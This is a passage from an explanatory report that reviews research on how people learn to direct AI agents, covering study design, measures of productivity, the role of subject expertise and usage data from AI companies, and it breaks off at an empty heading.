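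Randomising the order cancels out practice and fatigue if they are equal in both directions, but with chat and agents they probably aren't. Suppose a fresh user takes 40 minutes with chat and 15 with an agent. Half of the bookkeepers use chat first, keep asking for one formula at a time when they move to the agent, and take 25 minutes with it. The other half start with the agent, and still take 40 minutes when they move to chat. The study would report an average of 20 minutes for the agent, a saving of half, although a fresh user saves well over half. The average also hides the gap between 15 and 25 minutes, which is the harm done by chat habits and what the claim about newcomers depends on. Researchers should therefore report the two orders separately.

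Matched before-and-after studies can cover far more people than trials. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They paired each developer who adopted AI coding tools with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because someone who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have used it privately. To check whether people simply take up new tools when they are about to be busy, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

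This design combines the effects of practice and model improvement, since developers get better at using the tool after adoption while the tool also improves. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that much of the change came from the models. Because the controls come from a year earlier, the design also counts anything else that changed for programmers between the two years as an effect of AI.

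### An experiment that split an upgrade in two

*As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run in December 2023. The tools are out of date, but the method is still one of the clearest ways to separate the effect of a better model from that of a better user. About 1,900 people tried to copy a target picture by describing it to an image generator, and each made at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three tools without saying which: DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model secretly rewriting the person's descriptions.

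The researchers then ran the written descriptions, or prompts, again on the model that their authors had not used. According to the journal version, by Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, similarity to the target picture improved as follows, compared with DALL-E 2 users on their own model:

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
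|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (could be chance) | +0.0164 |

The upgrade's total effect was 0.0164, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Using old prompts on the new model accounted for 51% of this effect, and the remaining 48% or so came from prompts written for the new model, which were 24% longer. The participants were ordinary members of the public who adapted their prompts within a single session of at most 25 minutes.

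The split depends on which change comes first. Switching to the new prompts before the new model would credit the prompts with 0.0020 and the model with 0.0144, or 88% of the gain, because the new prompts helped little without the new model. The figure of "about half" is best read as the share of the gain people lose if they keep their old prompts after an upgrade. Because nobody in the experiment moved from one model to the other, the experiment doesn't show how much experienced users of the old model would have lost or how quickly they would have adjusted.

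In the summer of 2025, Jahani and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,850 people and the same two models, but asked for a logo that met a short brief. This time the model accounted for about 93% of the gain and the prompts for about 7%, which could have been chance. The secret rewriting removed 58% of the upgrade's benefit when people were copying a picture, but made no clear difference to the logos. The user contributed much more when the task had a definite target than when many results were acceptable. A reconciliation has a definite target, so it is more like the copying task.

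Researchers could apply the same method to autonomous agents by giving this year's agent the briefs written for last year's. The method works less well for interactive agents, because the bookkeeper's second message responds to what the original agent did, and another agent might have done something else.

### Time, counts, tokens or value

Researchers also need to decide what counts as doing better. Suppose the owner of the bookkeeper's firm wants a chart of how every customer's payment habits have changed over several years. It would take 20 hours of the bookkeeper's time by hand and 2 hours with an agent. The owner would give up at most 3 hours of the bookkeeper's other work to have it. The agent therefore leaves the firm only 1 hour better off, because nobody would have made the chart without it, but a study that compared the two times would report 18 hours saved.

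METR calls this a "Cadillac task" and, in a May note, calculated how far such tasks can distort the results (METR, 2026). In its example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer uses the same hours to write four documents and make eight changes. The old day's work would now take six hours, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, at 41% under METR's example formula. If AI instead makes code changes five times as fast, the gain is 67% for the old day's work, 200% for the new day's work and 124% in value. The faster the tool, the more the measured gain depends on which list of tasks the researcher uses, so the problem is worse for agents than it was for autocomplete.

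METR's ordering assumes that people spend their time sensibly and know what AI speeds up. The effect for a newcomer or a veteran with the wrong idea of what an agent can do might fall outside those limits.

Survey respondents also report larger gains in speed than in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Both figures are probably too high, since developers in an earlier METR trial overestimated the time saved by 40 percentage points on average. Respondents with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, but this also compares different people at one time, so it can't separate the effect of practice from the abilities of early adopters.

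Records of what people did with agents don't rely on memory, but they don't show how much the work was worth. In a February note, METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff actually spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In a check of eight finished code changes, a staff member would not have made 3.5 of them without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated manual time.

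That note also gives a practical way to time someone who runs several agents at once. It divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window once if the person typed anything in it, however many agents were working. The person with the highest savings ran more than two main agents at a time on average. A trial that assigns one task at a time would miss the advantage of running agents in parallel, which may be an experienced user's main advantage.

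Time saved on a task may not increase output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) points out that workers may use it to rest during the working day, which makes them better off without showing up in productivity figures. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that average time savings overstate what an organisation gains when mistakes slip through review and create work later. For example, an agent might save a bookkeeper 15 minutes but mark an instalment as a duplicate payment, so that a colleague later spends an hour on the phone with an angry customer.

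Output counts are easy to collect, but the result can depend on which count is used. Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and software releases by 20%. Anthropic makes a similar point with the example of a developer who makes ten changes in a day, nine of them minor edits to documentation. Epoch AI, a research group, weights each change by the hours an engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. This corrects for the size of a change but not its value, so the owner's chart would count as 20 hours of work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, found that agents leave many visible traces in shared code, but that the traces are incomplete, differ between products and change quickly, which makes agents' output difficult to count.

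OpenAI compares its business customers by how many tokens they use, which measures how much the AI has processed. A vague brief that needs three attempts uses more tokens than a clear brief that works the first time, so a struggling beginner can look like an advanced user.

Value is the right measure in principle but the hardest to observe, partly because it depends on the rest of the job. In a July note on AI researchers, METR (2026) showed that the worth of faster coding depends on whether coding and other work can substitute for each other, and tested a range of assumptions because nobody knows which is right. Suppose the bookkeeper spends half the day on reconciliations and half advising clients, and an agent makes reconciliations four times as fast. If each reconciliation must come with the same amount of advice, total output rises by 60%. If clients would buy reconciliations alone,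 the bookkeeper can drop the advice, and total output becomes four times as large. For comparing two groups of people, the best compromise is to give them a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers and measure each person's own time, including checking and any later corrections.

### A direct test of the claim

To test the strong reading, in which newcomers and veterans both use agents, researchers would recruit bookkeepers who have never used an agent, some with years of chat experience and some with none, and start them all on the same day with the same frozen agent. Everyone would then have the same tenure, date and start date throughout the study, so any difference between the groups would have to come from chat history or from some other difference between people who took up chat and people who did not.

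That other difference is a serious problem. Merali's professionals rated their familiarity with AI tools at 3.6 out of 5 on average, and an office worker who had never used a chat assistant by late 2026 would be unusual in other ways as well. One safeguard is to have everyone do several reconciliations by hand before the study, so that researchers can compare people who are equally good at the work. A stronger one is to recruit only people without chat experience and give a random half of them three months of chat before everyone starts on the agent. Three months can't reproduce four years of habit, but similar results from the two versions of the study would be hard to dismiss.

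Each week, the participants would get new reconciliations of similar difficulty, in random order, with traps such as the customer who pays in instalments. They would do several at a time and could run as many agents as they liked. Graders who did not know which group each participant was in would count the mistakes. A random half of each group would receive a saved brief and a checklist on the first day. If this closed the gap between the groups, it would show that a better workflow can substitute for experience. Another random group of chat veterans would keep using chat, to test the weak reading, that agents beat chat regardless of who uses them.

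How scores change over time would be more informative than the final score. If the veterans start ahead and the newcomers catch up, chat skill carries over and the strong reading is wrong. If the veterans start behind and catch up, chat habits do only temporary harm. If the two groups start level and the veterans stop improving while the newcomers continue, old habits are holding the veterans back in a way that would produce a lasting reversal.

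The first days of agent use are therefore the most useful to measure. In the previous section's invented example, the veteran whose chat skills helped was 25% ahead of the newcomer on the first day and only about 6% ahead after three months. If bookkeepers within a group typically differ in speed by about 40%, a study would need roughly 50 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the gap on the first day, and roughly 650 per group after three months. A study that recruited people who had already used agents for three months would probably detect no effect of chat experience, even if it had made a real difference at the start.

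Freezing the agent also removes the updates that real users have to adapt to. After three months, the researchers could move everyone to a newer version on the same day and keep measuring. The chat veterans have already been through several new models. If that has taught them to question what they think the AI can't do, they should adjust faster than the newcomers, for whom this would be the first update.

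## What a person needs in order to direct an agent well

Nobody has yet run that experiment. A rougher way to judge whether chat experience helps with agents is to break the work of directing an agent into parts and ask which of them people practice in chat.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers direct their usual agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers started from Sheridan's framework for supervising autopilots and industrial robots, in which a person plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. With agents, the plan also serves as the instruction, because an agent can act on ordinary prose, and checking the finished work becomes a separate stage. The researchers also read 102 Reddit threads about working with coding agents. They marked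 1,114 relevant excerpts in the first 30 threads, of which 366 concerned reviewing finished work, 204 concerned planning and only 73 concerned watching the agent run. They didn't measure which habits produce better results.

### The parts of the job

A brief has to state the goal and what counts as done. One of the 19 developers usually writes down the situation, the success criteria and the things to watch out for. A Reddit user recommended writing one line before work starts, roughly that the job is done when a certain test passes and nothing outside a certain file has changed. The bookkeeper might write that the sheet must match every payment or include a reason why it can't, and that the total must equal the bank balance.

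Chat users seldom need to say in advance what counts as finished, since they read every answer and stop when they are satisfied. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 on Claude.ai, the company's chat product. People built on earlier answers to refine their work in 85.7% of them, though the figure is high partly because Anthropic left out conversations without several exchanges. In the 12.3% of conversations that produced something like a document or a program, people were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format than in the rest. So chat gives people some practice in saying what they want, but much less in deciding beforehand how to judge whether they got it.

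The agent also needs context that it can't find itself. It can open the invoices and the bank export, so the bookkeeper doesn't have to describe them, but no file records that one customer pays in instalments. People often leave such things out. One developer told Park and colleagues that most corrections were needed because the brief had left something out. In chat, people learn to notice omissions from wrong answers, which come back within seconds and take one more sentence to fix. With an autonomous agent, they have to anticipate omissions, which is harder. Another developer said that a plan never captures everything and that some gaps show up only in the result.

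People who use agents constantly have to choose how much to delegate, a decision that barely arises in chat because the person carries out every step anyway. The Reddit developers made small fixes by hand when typing the instruction would take longer, split large features into smaller pieces than they would have used themselves, and sometimes kept the riskiest design decisions. Yegge's argument that chat taught programmers to break up large jobs supports the idea that this skill transfers to agents. But a piece of work for chat has to fit in a single answer, whereas a piece for an agent can be a hundred times larger if the person can still check the result.

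Chat habits probably help least with checking an agent's work. A bookkeeper who pastes a formula from chat into a sheet sees at once if it fails on every row. An agent has already found and fixed that kind of error, so the mistakes that remain are those that produce no error message, such as two separate instalments marked as duplicates. In Anthropic's chat data, people who received a finished product were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context than people who received ordinary answers, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. Anthropic notes that they may have checked outside the conversation, for instance by running the program, and that some of these tasks may have needed less checking. Still, agents deliver finished products most of the time, so any habit of trusting finished products does more harm with agents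 than in chat.

When something goes wrong, the person can send a correction, fix the problem by hand, or stop the agent and write a better plan. Chat gives people a lot of practice in sending corrections. This is useful with an interactive agent, but a developer on Reddit complained that over a long session of fixes, the agent starts to build on its own earlier assumptions. Someone in the habit of sending another message may therefore be slow to start over with a better plan.

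### Knowing the subject

A bookkeeper who knows how the customers pay will be better at every part of directing an agent, even if they have hardly used AI. The largest study of how much this kind of knowledge matters is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

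Claude, not a researcher, read the transcripts and placed each user on one of five levels, from novice to expert, according to how well they seemed to know the task. It looked at how precisely they framed directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating applies to the task, not the person's career, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant, much like the bookkeeper in the earlier sections, who has never used the language Python but tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

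Claude also listed the decisions in each session and credited each one to the person or to itself. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four user prompts, and Claude took about ten actions after each. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

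The study's strictest measure is verified success, which a session met if Claude judged that the person achieved their goal and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or a saved code change. Anthropic counted a session as troubled if the transcript showed errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, and counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code.

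| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by Claude per prompt | about 5 | about 12 (experts) |
| Words written by Claude per prompt | about 600 | about 3,200 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
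| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the improvement comes in going from novice to intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit and deep mastery adds only a little.

Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Anthropic therefore compared success rates only between sessions from the same month, with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, by people who either all had software jobs or all did not. The first two rows of the table are raw figures, which overstate the experts' advantage. With similar adjustments, each step up the scale brought 9% more actions per prompt. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41% more, compared with 140% more in the raw figures. Much of the difference in how long Claude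 works between prompts must therefore come from the kinds of work experts bring, or from which model they use.

The recovery figures are harder to interpret, because experts hit trouble less often and their troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as novices'. Anthropic suggests this could explain part of the gap, because novices may have been stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones. But hard problems should make recovery less likely, so the real advantage of expertise may be larger than the table shows.

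Occupation mattered much less. Claude could infer it in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names and vocabulary. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in 30% of their sessions and everyone else in 26%. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%, and the gap stayed about the same over the seven months as both groups improved. On the looser measure of partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. All of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than it. The managers' result fits Mollick's view that directing an agent is a form of management, though Anthropic adds that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when a job is done, which counts as evidence of success.

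### What the expertise rating can and can't separate

The rating is meant to measure how well a person knows the task, not how experienced they are with the tool. If it does, someone who knows the subject but is new to agents starts out better placed than an experienced chat user who doesn't know the subject. For example, a bookkeeper who has closed monthly accounts for twenty years would have an advantage over the office's keenest ChatGPT user.

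However, none of the comparisons holds tenure constant, and using agents also teaches people the habits that Claude took as signs of expertise. Someone who has learned through months of practice to write precise briefs and ask for tests would look like an expert to Claude, even with an ordinary knowledge of bookkeeping. Asking for tests raises the expertise rating, and if the tests pass, a success also counts as verified. A session that goes badly may also make its user look like a novice, because Claude ends up doing the correcting.

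The rise in partial success, from 77% to more than 90%, is less affected by the problem with tests because partial success doesn't require hard evidence. But the same model still judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. Anthropic checked some of Claude's labels against automatic records and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. No such record exists for expertise, and Anthropic acknowledges that these classifiers are hard to validate at scale. The study also leaves out jobs that people hand over in a single prompt through the command line, so it provides little evidence about autonomous agents.

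A smaller laboratory study avoids the circularity by testing people's knowledge separately. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, asked 100 students in Zurich to build small web applications by writing prompts to an AI agent. The researchers hid the code, so students could judge the applications only by how they behaved, and one researcher graded the applications without knowing who had made them. Scores on a computer science test had a correlation of 0.39 with the grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The quality of a short essay had a correlation of 0.29. After the researchers adjusted for general reasoning ability, the correlation fell to 0.28 for the test and 0.19 for the essay, and the essay result could be due to chance.

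Knowledge of computing helped even people who could not see any code, perhaps because it teaches them to break a problem down and describe it exactly. Prompt quality, which a separate grader assessed, had a correlation of 0.48 with the results. Together, the computer science test and the essay accounted for only about 21% of the variation in grades. Other skills, luck and running out of time may explain much of the rest.

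### Whether there is a separate skill with AI

One of those other skills might be a general knack for working with AI, which years of chat would presumably develop. But among the Zurich students, those who said they used language models more often did worse at directing the agent (correlation −0.26). Thorgeirsson and colleagues had not planned this test and found the result surprising. Frequent users also wrote worse essays, and if weak writers turn to AI more, that would explain some of the pattern. Controlling for essay quality, using the published correlations, shrinks the figure to about −0.19, just short of statistical significance. The students rated their own usage on a five-point scale that measured frequency, not years of experience. This is weak evidence that chat does harm, but it does count against the belief that heavy chat use by itself prepares people for agents.

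Anand and Idan (2026) report the opposite in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, and asked them to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 0.56 out of 1 on the final exam and the others 0.48. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group, so the comparison is less reliable than the random assignment suggests.

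"AI interaction competence" predicted which students gained most from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan define this competence as the ability to write clear prompts, filter and verify the answers, and refine them over several rounds. Students who knew little about the subject gained more than the others if their competence was high, and much less if it was low.

This would be the best evidence that results depend on a skill with AI separate from knowledge of the subject, if it were clear what the researchers had measured. Their methods section lists competence among the things students assessed for themselves in a survey, but their results section describes it as inferred from behaviour and not self-assessed. A self-assessment might partly measure confidence. Skill with AI is also hard to separate from knowledge of this subject, because students who are good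 at using language models probably know something about how they work, and competence correlated moderately with scores on the first exam.

Anand and Idan also tested three kinds of help for beginners in the ChatGPT group. Those given a roadmap of topics in a recommended order averaged 0.45, against 0.38 for those without one, and their scores varied less. The difference in averages fell just short of statistical significance. The roadmap seemed to help the least competent most, which suggests that some of what looks like skill with AI is knowing what to ask about, and that a written list of topics can supply that knowledge. An extra hour of study a day made no difference, and that group averaged 0.37. The researchers say that 60 to 90 minutes of training in prompting and checking can raise the performance of the weakest, but none of their groups received such training.

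The experiment tested chat and measured what students learned, which may be why prior knowledge mattered so little there and so much in the Claude Code sessions. A student using a chat assistant can learn the subject along the way by asking questions, but the bookkeeper who hands an agent 400 invoices needs to know the rules before it starts, or at least before approving its output.

### Finishing a job without understanding it

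An agent can also leave its user knowing less about the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only general advice or snippets of five lines or fewer. Nobody told the students they would have to answer questions afterwards.

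The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot users, but did worse when they had to answer questions about their own code without looking at it. They correctly chose which of two equivalent snippets came from their program 59% of the time, not far above guessing, compared with 96% for the chatbot users. They identified the purpose of a piece of code 63% of the time, against 86%. The two groups did about equally well, at 74% and 75%, when asked how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed.

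Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups scored about the same. Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting with a better website raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, while understanding it less well lowered them by about 20.

The chatbot in this experiment was much more limited than ChatGPT, which will write the whole game if asked. The people using it were closer to people writing code by hand with a good reference book. Early chat users who spent years pasting in complete programs may have understood them as poorly as the agent users understood theirs, so the study is not evidence that chat veterans have kept a better understanding of their work. The study also used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and a single short project.

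Not understanding an agent's work may make the agent harder to supervise later. Suppose an agent wrote the bookkeeper's matching program in March, and the bookkeeper checked that the total was right but never looked at the rules. In June the bank starts to combine several customers' payments into one line. The total still balances, so the usual check passes, and a bookkeeper who doesn't know that the program matches on amount and date has no reason to suspect a problem. Even after a customer complains, the bookkeeper will find it hard to write a good brief for the repair without knowing what the program does now. Weak understanding can therefore harm the context the bookkeeper gives the agent, the checking and the recovery, and the bookkeeper may become more dependent on the agent just when its work needs more scrutiny.

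Among the agent users, students with weaker backgrounds in web programming produced websites as accurate as those of stronger students, but understood their own websites less well. A manager who looked only at the finished websites could not tell which students were fit to supervise the next version.

Nobody has tested this chain from start to finish. Balepur and colleagues measured how well students extended their code without an agent, but not how well they caught an agent's mistakes. The students who used agents still had a good grasp of how the website would behave, which may matter more for supervising an agent than recognising the code. Similarly, the accountant in Anthropic's example directs Claude well without knowing any Python. The loss would be more serious if the agent took over the judgements involved in reconciling the accounts, because they draw on the knowledge that the expertise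 study found so useful. A newcomer who has only ever done the books through an agent might never acquire that knowledge.

People seem to use agents less for learning. In an earlier comparison, Anthropic found that people used Claude substantially less to acquire knowledge in Claude Code than in its chat product. Some Anthropic employees worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. The developers whom Park and colleagues studied on Reddit had remedies, such as reading along while the agent works. One regularly rewrites a risky function by hand to keep a mental map of the program, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

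## How quickly users improve with practice

A bookkeeper will probably write a better brief in the tenth week of using an agent than in the first. The sooner this improvement levels off, the sooner people who start later can catch up. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI tools, and it covers chat and programming much better than other work with agents.

### Six months with a chat assistant

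*Learning curves*, a report that Anthropic (2026) published in March, found that people get better results the longer they have used Claude. It used one million Claude.ai conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. As with the expertise ratings in the previous section, Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to judge from the transcripts whether each conversation had succeeded.

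Conversations by long-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Because those users bring different work, the researchers next compared conversations only within the same narrow task, such as financial analysis and valuation for a specific company, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. When they also allowed for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, the gap was about 4 points, or one extra success in every 25 conversations. The report's opening summary gives the difference as 10%, which is a relative figure. The raw averages, reproduced in the online summary *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), are 73.1% and 66.7%.

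A single week's sample can't separate the effect of practice from differences between early and late starters, and here those differences were large. The tasks with the longest-standing users included AI research and startup fundraising, while newer users asked for haikus, sports scores and party food. Signups had also risen around the time of the sample, which brought in more casual users. Comparing people within the same task removes differences in what they ask for, but not differences in ability.

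The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up. Suppose that half of new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 67.5%. If three in five of the weaker half leave within six months, the remaining users average 70.7%, a gain of about 3 points even if no one improved. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and says its controls rule out only simple versions of them.

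Even so, the effect of practice could be larger than 4 points. If people do most of their learning in their first few weeks, most of the newer group had already done it by February, and the comparison would miss it. The comparison also treats someone who signed up seven months earlier the same as someone who joined when Claude first appeared in March 2023. Long-standing users did somewhat better, but they could have taken two weeks or two years to reach that level.

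### Why long-standing users delegate less

Anthropic found that long-standing users of Claude in chat gave it a task to complete with little back-and-forth in 29.4% of their conversations, compared with 38.1% for newer users. A year earlier, it had suggested that the opposite might be true. Long-standing users more often refined a piece of work over several exchanges (28.2% against 24.5%) or used Claude to learn something (24.7% against 21.3%).

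This could be good judgement, since people who have read hundreds of first answers know how much a second request can improve them. It could also be the same habit that leads experienced chat users to ask an agent for one formula at a time. A third possibility is that experienced users delegate as much as anyone, but in a different product. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the traffic that includes Claude Code. A bookkeeper who now sends reconciliations to an agent and uses chat to talk through an awkward letter to a client would look in this sample like someone who rarely delegates.

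Heavy users of OpenAI's products have moved much of their work from chat to agents. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex produced 63.3% of the text, measured in tokens, that business accounts generated across Codex and ChatGPT, though only a minority of business users had taken it up. Among individual account holders, very few used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the text. These figures exaggerate how much work has moved, because agents produce far more text per job than chat does, but the people who delegate most clearly no longer do all their work in the chat window.

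The February sample doesn't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't link a person's chats to the same person's use of Claude Code. The difference in delegation is also a raw average, unadjusted for the kind of task. Newer users ask more questions that need no refinement, such as what last night's score was, so part of the gap may not reflect how people prefer to work. A researcher with data from both products could check whether people's chats change in the month after they first open Claude Code.

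### The same developers over two years

Following the same people over time removes some of these problems. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed month-by-month logs, from October 2022 to autumn 2024, of 800 developers who used JetBrains code editors. Half had used JetBrains' AI assistant, which offers autocomplete and chat, every month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it.

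The number of characters AI users typed grew by an average of 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Their monthly deletions grew by 102, compared with 7.6 for non-users. That is about 17 extra deletions for every 100 extra characters among AI users, and about 10 among non-users. AI users also switched back to the editor from other windows slightly more often over time, while non-users did so less often.

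These trends are not learning curves, because they begin in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, while people in the AI group only had to be using the assistant from April 2024. The researchers also fitted one straight line to the whole period, so a burst of learning followed by a plateau would look the same as slow, steady change. Sergeyuk and colleagues note that the AI users were more active from the start, and that some of the "non-users" may have used other AI tools. Typing would be an even worse measure for agents, since a developer who directs one well may type hardly any code.

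In a separate survey of 62 developers who used AI, about 82% said it had made them more productive, but roughly half had noticed no change in how often they edited code or switched between tasks. If people often miss changes in how they work, their estimates of how long it took them to learn a tool may be unreliable.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how people with different amounts of experience handle Claude Code in interactive sessions. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the stretch of work between a person's message and the point where Claude stops. People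 with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check every step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced chat users have to make roughly the same change when they move to agents, since approving each action is the way of using an agent that most resembles chat.

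The records don't show that practice caused the change. The default setting pushes newcomers towards approving each action by hand, so some people may have found the setting that turns this off. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder jobs. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results in mid-February. Anyone with 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day, including weekends, and may well have trusted the agent more than most from the start.

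If the curve does reflect learning, that learning slows considerably with experience. The share of sessions without approvals rose by about 20 points between 50 and 750 sessions. That is nearly four doublings, or roughly 5 points per doubling if the rise was even. Someone who starts five sessions every working day would take two weeks to complete the first doubling and sixteen weeks to complete the fourth. Anthropic thinks the interruption rate may already be flattening among the most experienced users, but there are too few of them to be sure.

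Users who trust an agent more don't necessarily direct it better. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). A better brief would have prevented some of these interruptions, so a rising interruption rate doesn't clearly show growing skill. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models also improved over those months, which may explain part of the change.

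Anthropic argues that better models do not fully explain why the longest turns grew. The top one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 in January, rising smoothly rather than jumping at each new release. Growing trust would produce that pattern, although Demirer and colleagues found that developers' output did follow the major launches. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so whatever the heaviest users had learned had not changed ordinary use.

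### Two focus days with robotics engineers

In a small study published in October 2026, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold examined the quality of people's work with an agent as well as their habits. They observed four engineers at AKE Technologies, which programs industrial robots, on two days eight weeks apart. On each day, every engineer did three tasks with an agent and three without AI, and the two halves swapped on the second day. The tasks were typical of their work, such as reversing a robot's path or stacking batteries, and had time limits of 30 to 60 minutes. The agent was Claude Code running on GPT-OSS 120B, a model the company could keep on its own server to protect its customers' confidential code.

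For the first day, the researchers wrote three reusable sets of instructions (skills) and showed the engineers how to call them up, but the engineers used only one, once. The researchers therefore set up the agent to read the programming manual, the task descriptions and a file of rules automatically on the second day. The team lead scored the work from 1 to 5, knowing which solutions had come from the agent, and a program checked the code against the company's standards.

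| | Day 1, with agent | Day 1, without AI | Day 2, with agent | Day 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished in time | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Average mark for working correctly | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Average mark for code quality | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Average mark for readability | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Solutions with no breach of standards | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
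| Reported minutes of planning per task | 12.8 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 4.3 |

Fares and Herbold describe a strong learning curve, but the table shows only a weak one. The clearest improvement with the agent was in following the company's standards, which they attribute at least partly to the manual that the agent now read by itself. Planning time fell by 4.6 minutes with the agent and by 4.5 without AI, probably because the engineers had got used to the kinds of task. The halves swapped, so the engineers who used the agent on a given task were different on the second day, and one of the four engineers was away.

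The engineers got used to working in a text-only terminal, which they found unfriendly on the first day and no longer mentioned on the second. They also asked more questions about the agent's commands. But they kept their most damaging habit on both days, which was to give the agent every change, even adding a comma. It regenerated large parts of the program each time. The agent's first answers were often a good start, but the conversations grew so long that it drifted away from them. Fares and Herbold say the engineers were used to chat and treated the agent the same way.

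This is the most direct evidence so far that a chat habit can outlast the first weeks with an agent. It is limited because Fares and Herbold encouraged the engineers to use the agent between the two days but give no figure for how much they did. Experience with AI also seemed to help. The engineer who used AI almost daily was the only one to finish a task with the agent on the second day, in 15 minutes. The engineer who rarely or never used AI finished no task with the agent on either day and was the most disappointed. With only four engineers, both patterns could be chance.

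### Estimates in hours and weeks

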